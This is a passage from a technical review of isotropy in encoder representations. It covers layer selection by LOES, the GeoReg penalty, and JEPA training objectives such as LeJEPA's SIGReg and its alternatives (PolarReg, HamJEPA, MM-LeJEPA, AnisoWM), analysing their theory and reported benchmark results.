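In the only comparison here that isolates isotropy, adding it to the fit with 64 texts raised accuracy by 5.3 points. Adding the other two terms then gave no further improvement.

The fit alone is a weak baseline, however. ModernBERT has 768 features, so with 64 or even 512 texts, ridge regression with a tiny penalty can reproduce the labels almost exactly from any layer. The error in step 1 is then nearly the same for every layer, and the tiny differences depend largely on the scale of the features. Step 2 fails too, because the first chosen layer already spans the whole space of the calibration texts, which leaves almost nothing of the others. LOES therefore chose layers mainly by isotropy and redundancy in these experiments.

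Layers drawn at random did better than layers chosen by fit alone. In a separate experiment on MTOP, four random layers reached 93.9% and LOES 94.5%. On a second task, sorting requests by scenario, the random layers reached 77.5% and LOES 78.5%. A readout on all 22 layers did about as well as the random four. Accuracies from different experiments aren't strictly comparable, since the last layer's score on MTOP varies from 78.1% to 81.4%. Still, the advantage of LOES over an arbitrary spread of layers looks closer to one percentage point than five. Choosing layers one by one with trained readouts did as well as LOES but took 14 minutes instead of 5 seconds.

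A sample of 64 also biases the isotropy ratio, but the layers mostly keep their order. A layer with a true participation ratio of 20 has a measured isotropy ratio of about 0.14, and one with 100 has about 0.23. That gap of 0.09 is larger than the greatest possible difference in fit, since always predicting the average label for 11 equally common classes gives a mean squared error of 0.083. At α = 1, the isotropy term can therefore outweigh the fit even when the fit is informative.

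Choosing a single layer is a cleaner test, because step 1 doesn't use redundancy or the class centres. For ModernBERT, LOES chose layer 3, which scored 92.5% on MTOP against 81.4% for the last layer. For BERT-base, it chose layer 7, which scored 96.1% against 96.7% for the last layer.

The isotropy term added little for speech. On a test of detecting faked voices with Wav2Vec 2.0, the fit term alone gave 95.5%, fit and redundancy together gave 97.9%, and all four terms gave 98.3%. The last 0.4 points must come from isotropy, because the other added term needs triangles of class centres and this task has only two classes. The redundancy term added 2.4 points, but some of that gain may also be due to isotropy.

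### Why might an even layer help?

Batra and colleagues justify the isotropy term with their theorem about ridge bias, but that bias is negligible at the ridge penalty they use, so it can't be the reason for the gains. Moreover, their final readout is a small network rather than a ridge regression. According to the appendix, it rescales each layer's features, maps them nonlinearly to 256 features, and feeds the joined result to a linear classifier.

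Short training is a more likely explanation for the advantage of isotropic layers. The readout trained for 15 epochs with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0001, which is about 900 steps on MTOP. AdamW usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, and the rate declined during training, so most weights could move by only about 0.05. Directions with little variance need large weights, so a readout trained this way can hardly use them. A more even spread of variance would help under these conditions, but the advantage would shrink if every readout trained to convergence with a tuned penalty. Nobody seems to have run that comparison on the chosen layers.

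Batra and colleagues make more cautious claims in their appendix than in their theorem. They write that isotropy "does not serve as a proxy for task relevance" and describe it as a way to keep the selection stable. They also concede that tasks with strong structure can favour particular directions, so forcing isotropy may not be optimal.

### Choosing layers by evenness alone

If LOES works mainly because of isotropy, choosing layers by isotropy should also work without labels. In their later study, Batra and colleagues tested this on 383 combinations of encoder, dataset, pooling method and readout. For each measure, they took the layer with the best value and compared its score with the last layer's.

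| Layer chosen by | Change from last layer (points) |
|---|---|
| Best possible choice | +3.00 |
| Combined index | +1.20 |
| Effective rank or RankMe | +0.45 |
| Highest participation ratio | −0.71 |
| Lowest anisotropy | −0.88 |
| Lowest condition number | −0.90 |
| Highest IsoScore | −2.07 |

Choosing the layer with the highest participation ratio, which ranks layers exactly as the isotropy ratio in LOES does, was worse than always taking the last layer. IsoScore should give the same ranking, so the gap between −0.71 and −2.07 must come from how the two measures were computed, for example from centring. Choosing the layer with the lowest "iso-ratio" lost 9.0 points. If that is the isotropy ratio from LOES, a very uneven spectrum is a useful sign of a poor layer, even though choosing the layer with the most even spectrum gives poor results.

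The combined index adds up four things: how far the spectrum departs from a power law, effective rank, a stability term based on the condition number and intrinsic dimension, and a mild preference for layers about four fifths of the way through the network. Removing effective rank reduced the index's gain to zero, and removing the depth preference reduced it to 0.73. Effective rank may do better than the participation ratio because it is more sensitive to small eigenvalues.

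*LAYERSCOPE* ran a similar test on seven video and multimodal models, measuring how far the layer chosen by each method fell short of the best one. Over 21 combinations of model and task, the average shortfall was 1.43 points for RankMe, 2.49 for always using the last layer and 3.99 for effective rank after standardising every feature. RankMe beat the last layer in 8 cases, tied in 9 and lost in 4. As with the text models, the models trained as embedders did best at or near their final layer.

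### GeoReg

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so layers that had even spectra may lose them. Batra and colleagues therefore add a penalty called GeoReg to the task loss. It acts on the joined features z of each training batch:

0.1 · [Var(μ_i) − log(A + ε)]

Here Var(μ_i) is the variance of the eigenvalues of the batch covariance, A is the area of the triangle formed by three randomly chosen class centres, and ε again prevents numerical problems.

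The first part alone would be a poor measure of evenness, because shrinking all the features lowers it without changing the shape of the spectrum (halving them divides it by 16). The second part counteracts this by rising when the triangle shrinks. Ignoring ε, the penalty for a spectrum of any shape is lowest at the scale where the variance of the eigenvalues is ½, and at that scale it depends only on A divided by the eigenvalues' standard deviation. Training can therefore reduce GeoReg by moving the classes apart relative to that standard deviation, as well as by evening out the eigenvalues. A batch of 256 images also can't have an even spectrum across the 768 joined features, because at least 513 of the eigenvalues are zero.

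With three layers of a trainable DINOv2, GeoReg raised accuracy on all seven image datasets, by 1.0 point on scenes, 0.8 on car models and Mini-ImageNet, and 0.1 on the other four. Changes of 0.1 are too small to mean much, because the standard deviation across repeated runs of the frozen encoder was as high as 1.2 points. On predicting emojis in tweets with BERT-base, the last layer scored 30.15%, a version of VICReg's variance and covariance penalties 30.69%, and GeoReg 31.04%. Without a penalty, validation accuracy on this task rose and then declined after several thousand steps. GeoReg prevented most of the decline, but keeping the best checkpoint would also avoid it. These tests used both parts of GeoReg together, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from more even eigenvalues or from better-separated classes.

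## Should an encoder be trained to produce isotropic features?

Engineers can rescale features or choose layers after training, or they can use a training objective that favours the spectrum they want. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun proposed in 2025, takes the second approach by pushing an encoder's output towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution. In 2026 several groups argued for other targets, and their arguments differ mainly in their assumptions about later tasks.

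### Collapse and VICReg

The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a common way to train an encoder without labels. The engineer makes several altered copies, or views, of each image and trains the encoder so that the representation of one view predicts that of another. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes this prediction perfect, but its representations are useless. Researchers call this failure complete collapse and its milder form dimensional collapse.

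Most methods add a mechanism to avoid collapse. Some push the representations of different images apart. Others use a slowly updated copy of the network, called a teacher, to produce the prediction targets. Balestriero and LeCun consider these mechanisms brittle because each needs careful tuning and none comes with a guarantee.

VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, penalises collapse directly. Alongside a term that pulls views of one image together, it has two penalties on each batch of representations. If s_j is the standard deviation of coordinate j and C_jk is the covariance of coordinates j and k, they are

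variance: (1/d) Σ_j max(0, 1 − s_j)

covariance: (1/d) Σ_{j≠k} C_jk²

VICReg's variance penalty discourages any coordinate's standard deviation from falling below 1, and its covariance penalty discourages correlation between coordinates. Both penalties are zero for uncorrelated features with variances (4, 2, 1, 1), so they alone don't require equal eigenvalues. But the term that pulls views together is smaller when the features are smaller, so it tends to push every variance down towards the floor of 1. A nearly flat spectrum is therefore a by-product of preventing collapse in VICReg, whereas it is part of the goal in LeJEPA.

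### Why LeJEPA aims for a Gaussian

The linear lemmas behind LeJEPA concern only the covariance of the features, so they can't single out a Gaussian. That part of the argument comes from readouts that average the labels of nearby examples. Consider a readout that predicts the answer for a new input at point q by averaging the answers of all training inputs within distance r of it. Let η(q) be the true answer at q and p the density of the features. Balestriero and LeCun show that for small r the readout's bias is approximately

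bias(q) = r²/(d + 2) · [∇η(q)·∇log p(q) + ½Δη(q)]

The gradient ∇η gives the direction and rate at which the answer changes, and ∇log p points towards denser regions. If the answer changes in the direction where the data get denser, more neighbours lie on that side and pull the average towards their values. The last term, Δη, is the curvature of the answer, which biases the average even where the density is flat.

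To average over unknown tasks, they assume that the gradient of the target has no preferred direction. At every point, its mean over tasks is zero and its expected square is the same number, τ², along every direction. They also need the gradient to be uncorrelated with the curvature. The part of the average squared bias that depends on the density is then proportional to τ²J(p), where

J(p) = average of ‖∇log p‖² over the data

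is called the Fisher information. The rest of the proof has two steps:

1. Among all densities with covariance eigenvalues μ_i, J(p) is at least Σ 1/μ_i, and only a Gaussian reaches this minimum.
2. For a fixed total variance, Σ 1/μ_i is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal.

The isotropic Gaussian is therefore the unique minimiser. The sum Σ 1/μ_i also measures the instability of least-squares weights and, as before, is 2 for the even encoder and 10.5 for the uneven one.

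The result is weaker for kernel readouts, which weight nearby examples by their distance. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the isotropic Gaussian minimises an upper bound on the squared bias over all targets with limited gradient and curvature, but another distribution could still have a smaller bias.

For a linear target the gradient is the weight vector, so assuming that the gradient has no preferred direction is the same as assuming the equal-weights prior. Under that prior a tuned ridge readout predicts best from an uneven spectrum, yet the neighbour readout seems to do better with an even one. Much of this difference arises because the comparison keeps the radius r fixed. At corresponding photographs, the uneven encoder's density is 2.3 times the even encoder's, so a small ball of the same radius contains 2.3 times as many neighbours and its average is less noisy. If we shrink the uneven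 encoder's radius until both readouts average the same number of neighbours, its squared bias falls from 10.5 to 2.0 in the same units, exactly the even encoder's value.

With two features, this tie holds for every spectrum. With three, the equivalent figures are 3.0 for eigenvalues (1, 1, 1), 4.0 for (1.45, 1.45, 0.1) and 1.9 for (2.8, 0.1, 0.1). So when the number of neighbours is fixed, isotropy is not always best, even under LeJEPA's assumption about tasks.

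The formula also describes a limit in which r shrinks while each ball still contains training examples, and real encoders are far from that limit. With 64 isotropic Gaussian features of variance 1, the chance that two random points lie within distance 1 of each other is roughly 10⁻⁵⁵. Practical nearest-neighbour readouts on such features average points that aren't close, so we can conclude little about them from the theorem.

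### How SIGReg enforces the target

If features follow an isotropic Gaussian with variance 1, their projection onto any direction is a standard normal distribution, and a theorem of Cramér and Wold implies that no other distribution has this property. LeJEPA's penalty, sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), draws random unit vectors a, projects a batch of N representations z_j onto each, and measures how far each set of N numbers is from standard normal. The measure is a statistic that Epps and Pulley published in 1983:

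T(a) = N ∫ |φ_a(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² g(t) dt

φ_a(t) = (1/N) Σ_j exp(i t a·z_j)

Here φ_a is the characteristic function of the projected batch, exp(−t²/2) is that of a standard normal, and g is a weight that decays for large t. SIGReg is the average of T(a) over the random directions.

Balestriero and LeCun considered two alternatives to the Epps–Pulley statistic, whose gradient is bounded for any input. Matching moments, such as the variance and the fourth moment, leads to unstable gradients if one uses many moments and to wrong solutions if one uses few. Tests based on sorted values are awkward to run across many processors. They recommend 1,024 directions and 17 values of t, and draw new directions at every training step. In their tests, 16 fresh directions per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones.

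The full objective combines SIGReg (weight 0.05) with a prediction loss (weight 0.95). The prediction loss pulls the representations of all views of an image towards the average representation of its large crops. The method has no teacher network and does not need to push particular pairs of images apart.

If the statistic in SIGReg checks only that each projection has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the method becomes a version of VICReg in the limit of many directions. Balestriero and LeCun advise against checking only these two moments, because features can have identity covariance without being Gaussian, as in their example of an X-shaped distribution. This doesn't matter for a ridge readout with plenty of data, because its error depends on the features only through their covariance. Any reason to prefer SIGReg to VICReg's simpler target must therefore come from the nonlinear theorem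 or from experiments.

### LeJEPA's results

With linear readouts on frozen encoders, LeJEPA reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet with a ViT-L (0.3 billion parameters), 78.5% with a ConvNeXtV2-Huge (0.66 billion) and 79% with a ViT-H. About 50 architectures from eight families, trained with LeJEPA on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, all reached between 91.5% and 95%. Few earlier methods work across architectures without changes, so this is good evidence that SIGReg prevents collapse reliably.

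Balestriero and LeCun tested transfer on eight smaller datasets. With all the labels, LeJEPA's ViT-L averaged 79.5%, compared with 78.5% for I-JEPA, which used a model twice as large and trained for three times as many epochs. An improved I-JEPA with the same model size and training length as the original averaged 80.7%. It also averaged higher than both LeJEPA encoders when the readout was trained on only one or ten labels per class.

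They also report that LeJEPA's training loss predicts accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across settings and nearly 0.99 after rescaling the loss. That would let engineers choose settings without labels. But the relationship can fail within a single run. In Kakati's small LeJEPA experiments, the loss kept falling after the readouts had started to get worse.

None of these results isolates the effect of isotropy on a readout. The theorem is about the features that the readout uses, which come from the encoder, but SIGReg acts on the output of a projector and doesn't directly control the spectrum of those features. In the ablations with a ViT-L trained for 100 epochs, narrowing the projector from 1,024 outputs to 64 raised accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.6 points, so forcing more directions to be isotropic didn't help.

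### Does SIGReg make features isotropic?

In November 2026, Das and Chaudhari tested whether SIGReg can distinguish a collapsed batch from an isotropic one. Using 64 features and batches of 256, they searched for batches that minimised SIGReg with only some directions active. They counted a batch as passing if it scored below the 95th percentile of 1,000 control batches drawn from an isotropic Gaussian. All the batches with 48 active directions passed, with lower scores than any control, and so did 90% of those with only 32. With 256 features, batches passed even when three quarters of the directions were inactive.

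Using more random projections doesn't help detect a collapse from 64 to 48 equally active directions in a batch of 256. If the total variance is fixed, the variance along most random projections stays close to 1, typically within 0.10. The variance of 256 samples from a true standard normal already fluctuates by 0.09, and extra projections can't remove that noise because they reuse the same 256 points. A batch of 1,024 did expose the collapse.

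Das and Chaudhari also prove that for centred Gaussian features whose total variance equals d, SIGReg's expected excess over its value on isotropic data is approximately proportional to

(N − 2) · (d/PR − 1)/(d + 2)

where PR is the participation ratio. SIGReg is therefore, on average, a noisy measurement of the participation ratio, and it gets weaker as d grows if the batch size and the ratio PR/d stay fixed.

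The weakness also appears in training. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 64 outputs, the participation ratio of 10,000 validation images was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200. Sampling error can't explain why these ratios are so far below 64, because an isotropic encoder would score 63.6 with that many images. Still, 40 out of 64 is a very even spectrum compared with those of ordinary encoders such as BERT-type models, whose last layers have ratios of about 4 to 6 out of 768.

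*Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* reports an experiment without a projector, in which SIGReg acted directly on the features that the readout used and did much worse. After 45 epochs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the 2,048 features had a participation ratio of about 36. LeJEPA's empirical successes thus came from encoders that only partly meet its isotropy target.

### Length, direction and PolarReg

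Das and Chaudhari also argue that the target itself is wrong. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. LeJEPA's prediction loss works against this. If all views of image i have length ρ_i, the loss is proportional to

Σ_i ρ_i² D_i

where D_i measures how much the directions of the image's views disagree. Suppose two images have disagreements of 1 and 4, and the available squared lengths are 50 and 80. Giving the longer vector to the image whose views agree makes the sum 280, while the reverse gives 370. Training therefore assigns short vectors to ambiguous images, such as a half-hidden animal, which tend to lie in directions between classes. Length then depends on direction. They measured this pattern in encoders trained with SIGReg as well as with their own method.

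Their regulariser, PolarReg, constrains length and direction separately. The lengths in a batch should be distributed like the lengths of samples from a d-dimensional Gaussian, so PolarReg sorts them and moves the k-th smallest towards the k-th quantile of that distribution. The directions should be uniform over the sphere, so the inner products between directions of different images should have mean 0 and variance 1/d. PolarReg also sorts these inner products and moves them towards known quantiles. This angular penalty rejected every collapsed batch that SIGReg had accepted.

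They compared several versions on ImageNet-100, using a ViT-B trained for 100 epochs with 256 regularised outputs. The accuracies are for linear readouts.

| Regulariser | Change from the row above | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | – | 78.92% |
| Length, direction and independence penalties | Same target, enforced more strictly | 79.98% |
| Length and direction penalties | Independence dropped | 81.00% |
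| PolarReg | Same target, better optimisation | 82.42% |

PolarReg gains 3.5 points of accuracy in three steps, and only the second changes the target. The first enforces LeJEPA's own target more strictly and adds 1.1 points, which is evidence in favour of isotropic Gaussian features over the less isotropic ones that SIGReg produces. The second drops independence from the target and adds 1.0 point. The third adds 1.4 points by replacing the penalties with a target vector for each representation, so that the two constraints no longer interfere and their weights no longer need retuning.

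The result also does little to weaken the case for equal eigenvalues, because PolarReg's target still requires them to be nearly equal. The variance along any direction is 1 plus the covariance between a vector's squared length and its squared cosine with that direction. This covariance can't exceed 2/√d, so with d = 64 features the participation ratio would be at least 60. In practice, the version with separate length and direction penalties had a ratio of 49 to 53 on Tiny-ImageNet, against 40 for SIGReg, so the more accurate method had the flatter spectrum. The paper's experiments are evidence against the Gaussian shape, but none of them varies the spectrum while keeping the rest fixed.

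The gains extend to the full ImageNet collection. After 100 epochs, a ViT-B reached 75.5% with PolarReg and 72.1% with LeJEPA, while a ViT-L reached 77.2% with PolarReg and 75.6% with LeJEPA. A ViT-L trained with PolarReg for 400 epochs reached 78.8%, compared with 77.0% for VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA that applies a different test to the projections. Older methods that use a teacher network remain competitive, and one of them, iBOT, reached 79.8% with the smaller ViT-B.

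On seven other datasets, the ViT-B trained with PolarReg for 100 epochs beat LeJEPA's on five, tied on flowers and lost by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. The largest gain was 9.2 points, on car models. These results are the most direct evidence about later tasks, and they show that dropping the Gaussian requirement and enforcing the rest more strictly helps on several of them.

Letting length depend on direction also makes length useful as a confidence score, because ambiguous images get short vectors. On ImageNet, a linear readout correctly classified 76.7% of all validation images and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest vectors.

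Other researchers have made larger changes to the target. According to Das and Chaudhari, SPHERE-JEPA trains features toward a uniform distribution on a sphere, whose covariance matrix also has equal eigenvalues, while UR-JEPA trains them to concentrate near a lower-dimensional subset.

### The best covariance for known tasks

If an engineer knows something about later tasks, the target covariance can reflect it. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs*, from May 2026, works this out for linear tasks y = w·z on centred features z. A positive definite matrix H describes the tasks by allowing only weights with

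wᵀH⁻¹w ≤ 1

so a task may put large weights on directions where H is large. The features have a fixed budget, which also depends on H: the trace of HΣ equals a constant c. The quantity to minimise is the largest variance that any allowed task can have, which is the largest eigenvalue of H^½ΣH^½. The eigenvalues of that matrix add up to c, so the largest is as small as possible when they are all equal, and this gives

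Σ = (c/d) H⁻¹

The best isotropic covariance under the same budget has a larger worst case. The ratio of the two is the price of isotropy,

d · (largest eigenvalue of H) / (trace of H)

which runs from 1, when H is a multiple of the identity, up to d.

For example, suppose H has the values 0.53 for body size and 10 for ear shape, and c = 2. The best covariance is the uneven encoder's, with eigenvalues (1.9, 0.1), and its worst-case task variance is 1. An isotropic encoder must give each feature a variance of 0.19 to stay within the budget, and its worst-case task variance is 1.9. Requiring isotropy therefore makes the worst case 1.9 times as large, close to the maximum factor of 2 for two features.

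Among tasks that use their full allowance (wᵀH⁻¹w = 1), the same covariance also makes the smallest task variance as large as possible. This is a more natural way to read the result, because the benefit of a small task variance isn't obvious and the paper states that its results aren't bounds on prediction error. In the example, the smallest variance is 1 with this covariance but only 0.1 with the isotropic encoder, whose weakest task is easily lost in noise.

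Neither reading implies that ridge readouts will do better. With the recommended covariance, a typical task in this class depends equally on every principal direction, because the squared weight on each direction is inversely proportional to its variance. This is the equal-power prior, and the matching rule then implies that ridge does best with equal eigenvalues.

The derivation also assumes that H is known. For an unknown H, the paper proves that any fixed covariance shape, including the isotropic one, can be up to d times worse than the best shape for some H. It therefore proposes constraining how one view predicts another, without fixing the covariance shape. Its method, HamJEPA, splits each representation into a "position" and a "momentum" and uses equations from mechanics to predict one view from another. Penalties keep the participation ratio and the volume of the features from falling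 too low.

On CIFAR-100, after 80 epochs and two training runs per method, the accuracies were:

| Method | Features | Nearest neighbours | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 2,048 | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| HamJEPA, ordinary network as predictor | 1,024 | 27.5% | 41.5% |
| HamJEPA | 1,024 | 34.7% | 43.9% |
| HamJEPA, predictor without the mechanical structure | 1,024 | 34.6% | 44.2% |

In single runs of 45 epochs on ImageNet-100, a linear readout reached 31.9% accuracy on HamJEPA's 1,024 features and 25.5% on SIGReg's 2,048. Both accuracies are low because the experiments leave out projectors, small crops and other standard parts of the training recipe. With a full recipe, Das and Chaudhari's SIGReg encoder reached 78.9% on ImageNet-100.

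The gain doesn't depend on the mechanical structure, since the version without it did as well. An ordinary predictor gave 7.3 of the 9.7 points gained in the linear readout. HamJEPA also isn't evidence for uneven spectra. On ImageNet-100 its spectrum was more even than SIGReg's, with a participation ratio of about 45 for its 1,024 position features, compared with 25 for the same number of SIGReg features. HamJEPA never estimates H, so its training didn't use the formula for the best covariance.

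### Sound and video

*MM-LeJEPA* (Bai, Gong and colleagues, 2026) changes the target for a case where some task structure is known in advance. The system has one encoder for sound and one for video, and joins their outputs. A dog's bark can be both heard and seen, so a task about barking may use the same content from both encoders, while a task about the colour of the dog's collar needs only the video. LeJEPA's target requires all the joined features to be uncorrelated, which penalises the encoders for representing the bark twice.

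They keep LeJEPA's nonlinear theorem but replace its assumption about gradients. The quantity to minimise becomes the trace of the product of W and the Fisher information matrix, where W is the average over tasks of the gradient times its transpose. LeJEPA is the case where W is a multiple of the identity. For Gaussian features whose principal directions match those of W, the trace is Σ W_i/μ_i. With a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when each μ_i is proportional to the square root of W_i. The uneven encoder, with eigenvalues in the ratio 19 to 1, would therefore be the best if targets typically changed 19 times as steeply along body size as along ear shape. The criterion still fixes the radius, so the earlier caveat about the number of neighbours also applies.

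For sound and video, Bai and colleagues assume that tasks have no preferred direction within either encoder's output, but that gradients on matching coordinates of the two outputs have a correlation ω. They also assume that one fixed linear map, the same for every task, matches up the content that the two encoders share. The best distribution is then a Gaussian in which each output is isotropic and matching coordinates have correlation ρ. By the square-root rule,

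ρ = (√(1+ω) − √(1−ω)) / (√(1+ω) + √(1−ω))

If ω = 0.8, then ρ = 0.5. The covariance of the joint features then has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5 in equal numbers, and the participation ratio is 80% of its maximum, so even strong sharing requires only mild anisotropy. If no task reads shared content, ω and ρ are both 0 and the target is isotropic, as in LeJEPA.

Nobody knows ω before training, so Bai and colleagues tune ρ. They enforce the target by applying a fixed whitening map to the joint features and passing the result to SIGReg. On AudioSet and VGGSound, two collections of labelled clips, they report results competitive with open-source audio-visual methods, with frozen encoders and after fine-tuning. Those methods differ from theirs in much more than the target, so this comparison doesn't show that a correlated target beats an isotropic one.

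### Planning with distances

The clearest harm from isotropy so far comes from a use with no readout at all. A world model predicts how a system, such as a simulated robot, will respond to actions. LeWorldModel, which trains its encoder with SIGReg, chooses the action sequence whose predicted final representation is closest to the representation of the goal. Kang and colleagues show that isotropic features distort this distance. If the states seen in training have covariance Σ and a linear encoder makes the features isotropic, squared distance between features equals, up to scale,

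(x − x_g)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x_g)

where x is the final state and x_g the goal. Suppose the state is a position whose two coordinates have variances of 1.9 and 0.1 in training. An error in the second coordinate then counts 19 times as much as an equal error in the first, whether or not the task cares.

The distortion doesn't matter if the system can reach the goal, since zero error is best under any weighting. When the goal is out of reach, the planner may trade one error against another in the wrong way. Kang and colleagues construct linear systems in which the prediction error goes to zero as random disturbances vanish, but the planner's regret, which measures how much worse its chosen actions are than the best ones, stays positive. They also tested a nonlinear encoder on a two-dimensional system. As they cut the disturbances 30-fold, prediction error fell substantially, but normalised regret stayed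 near 0.16 over ten training runs, close to the 0.1607 expected from the Σ⁻¹ weighting.

Their alternative, AnisoWM, uses a Gaussian target with uncorrelated coordinates and learns its variances v_1, …, v_d along with the encoder and the predictor. The variances must add up to d, and the largest may be at most κ times the smallest, so κ = 1 gives LeJEPA's target. During training, the regulariser divides each feature by its target standard deviation and applies SIGReg to the result. The planner uses the unscaled features, so it needs no changes.

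Kang and colleagues found that AnisoWM planned successfully more often than LeWorldModel in all four visual control environments they tried, and that its distances agreed better with how well the task had gone. Training produced a different spectrum in each environment, and allowing more anisotropy did not steadily improve planning.

The training objective does not depend on the planning task, so the learned spectrum reflects what is easy to predict. In Kang and colleagues' linear model, the prediction loss is smaller when the encoder gives less variance to directions where disturbances are large relative to the spread of states. If disturbances are equally large in every direction, those are the directions in which the states vary least, and isotropic features overweight them. AnisoWM should therefore help when errors in the predictable directions matter at least as much for the task as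 errors in the others. The analysis also shows that too much anisotropy can increase regret.

A planner that compares distances has no weights to fit, so the spectrum affects it as much as it affects cosine similarity. The results from the four environments are good evidence against isotropic features for planning by distance, but they don't show whether a fitted readout would benefit from the same change.
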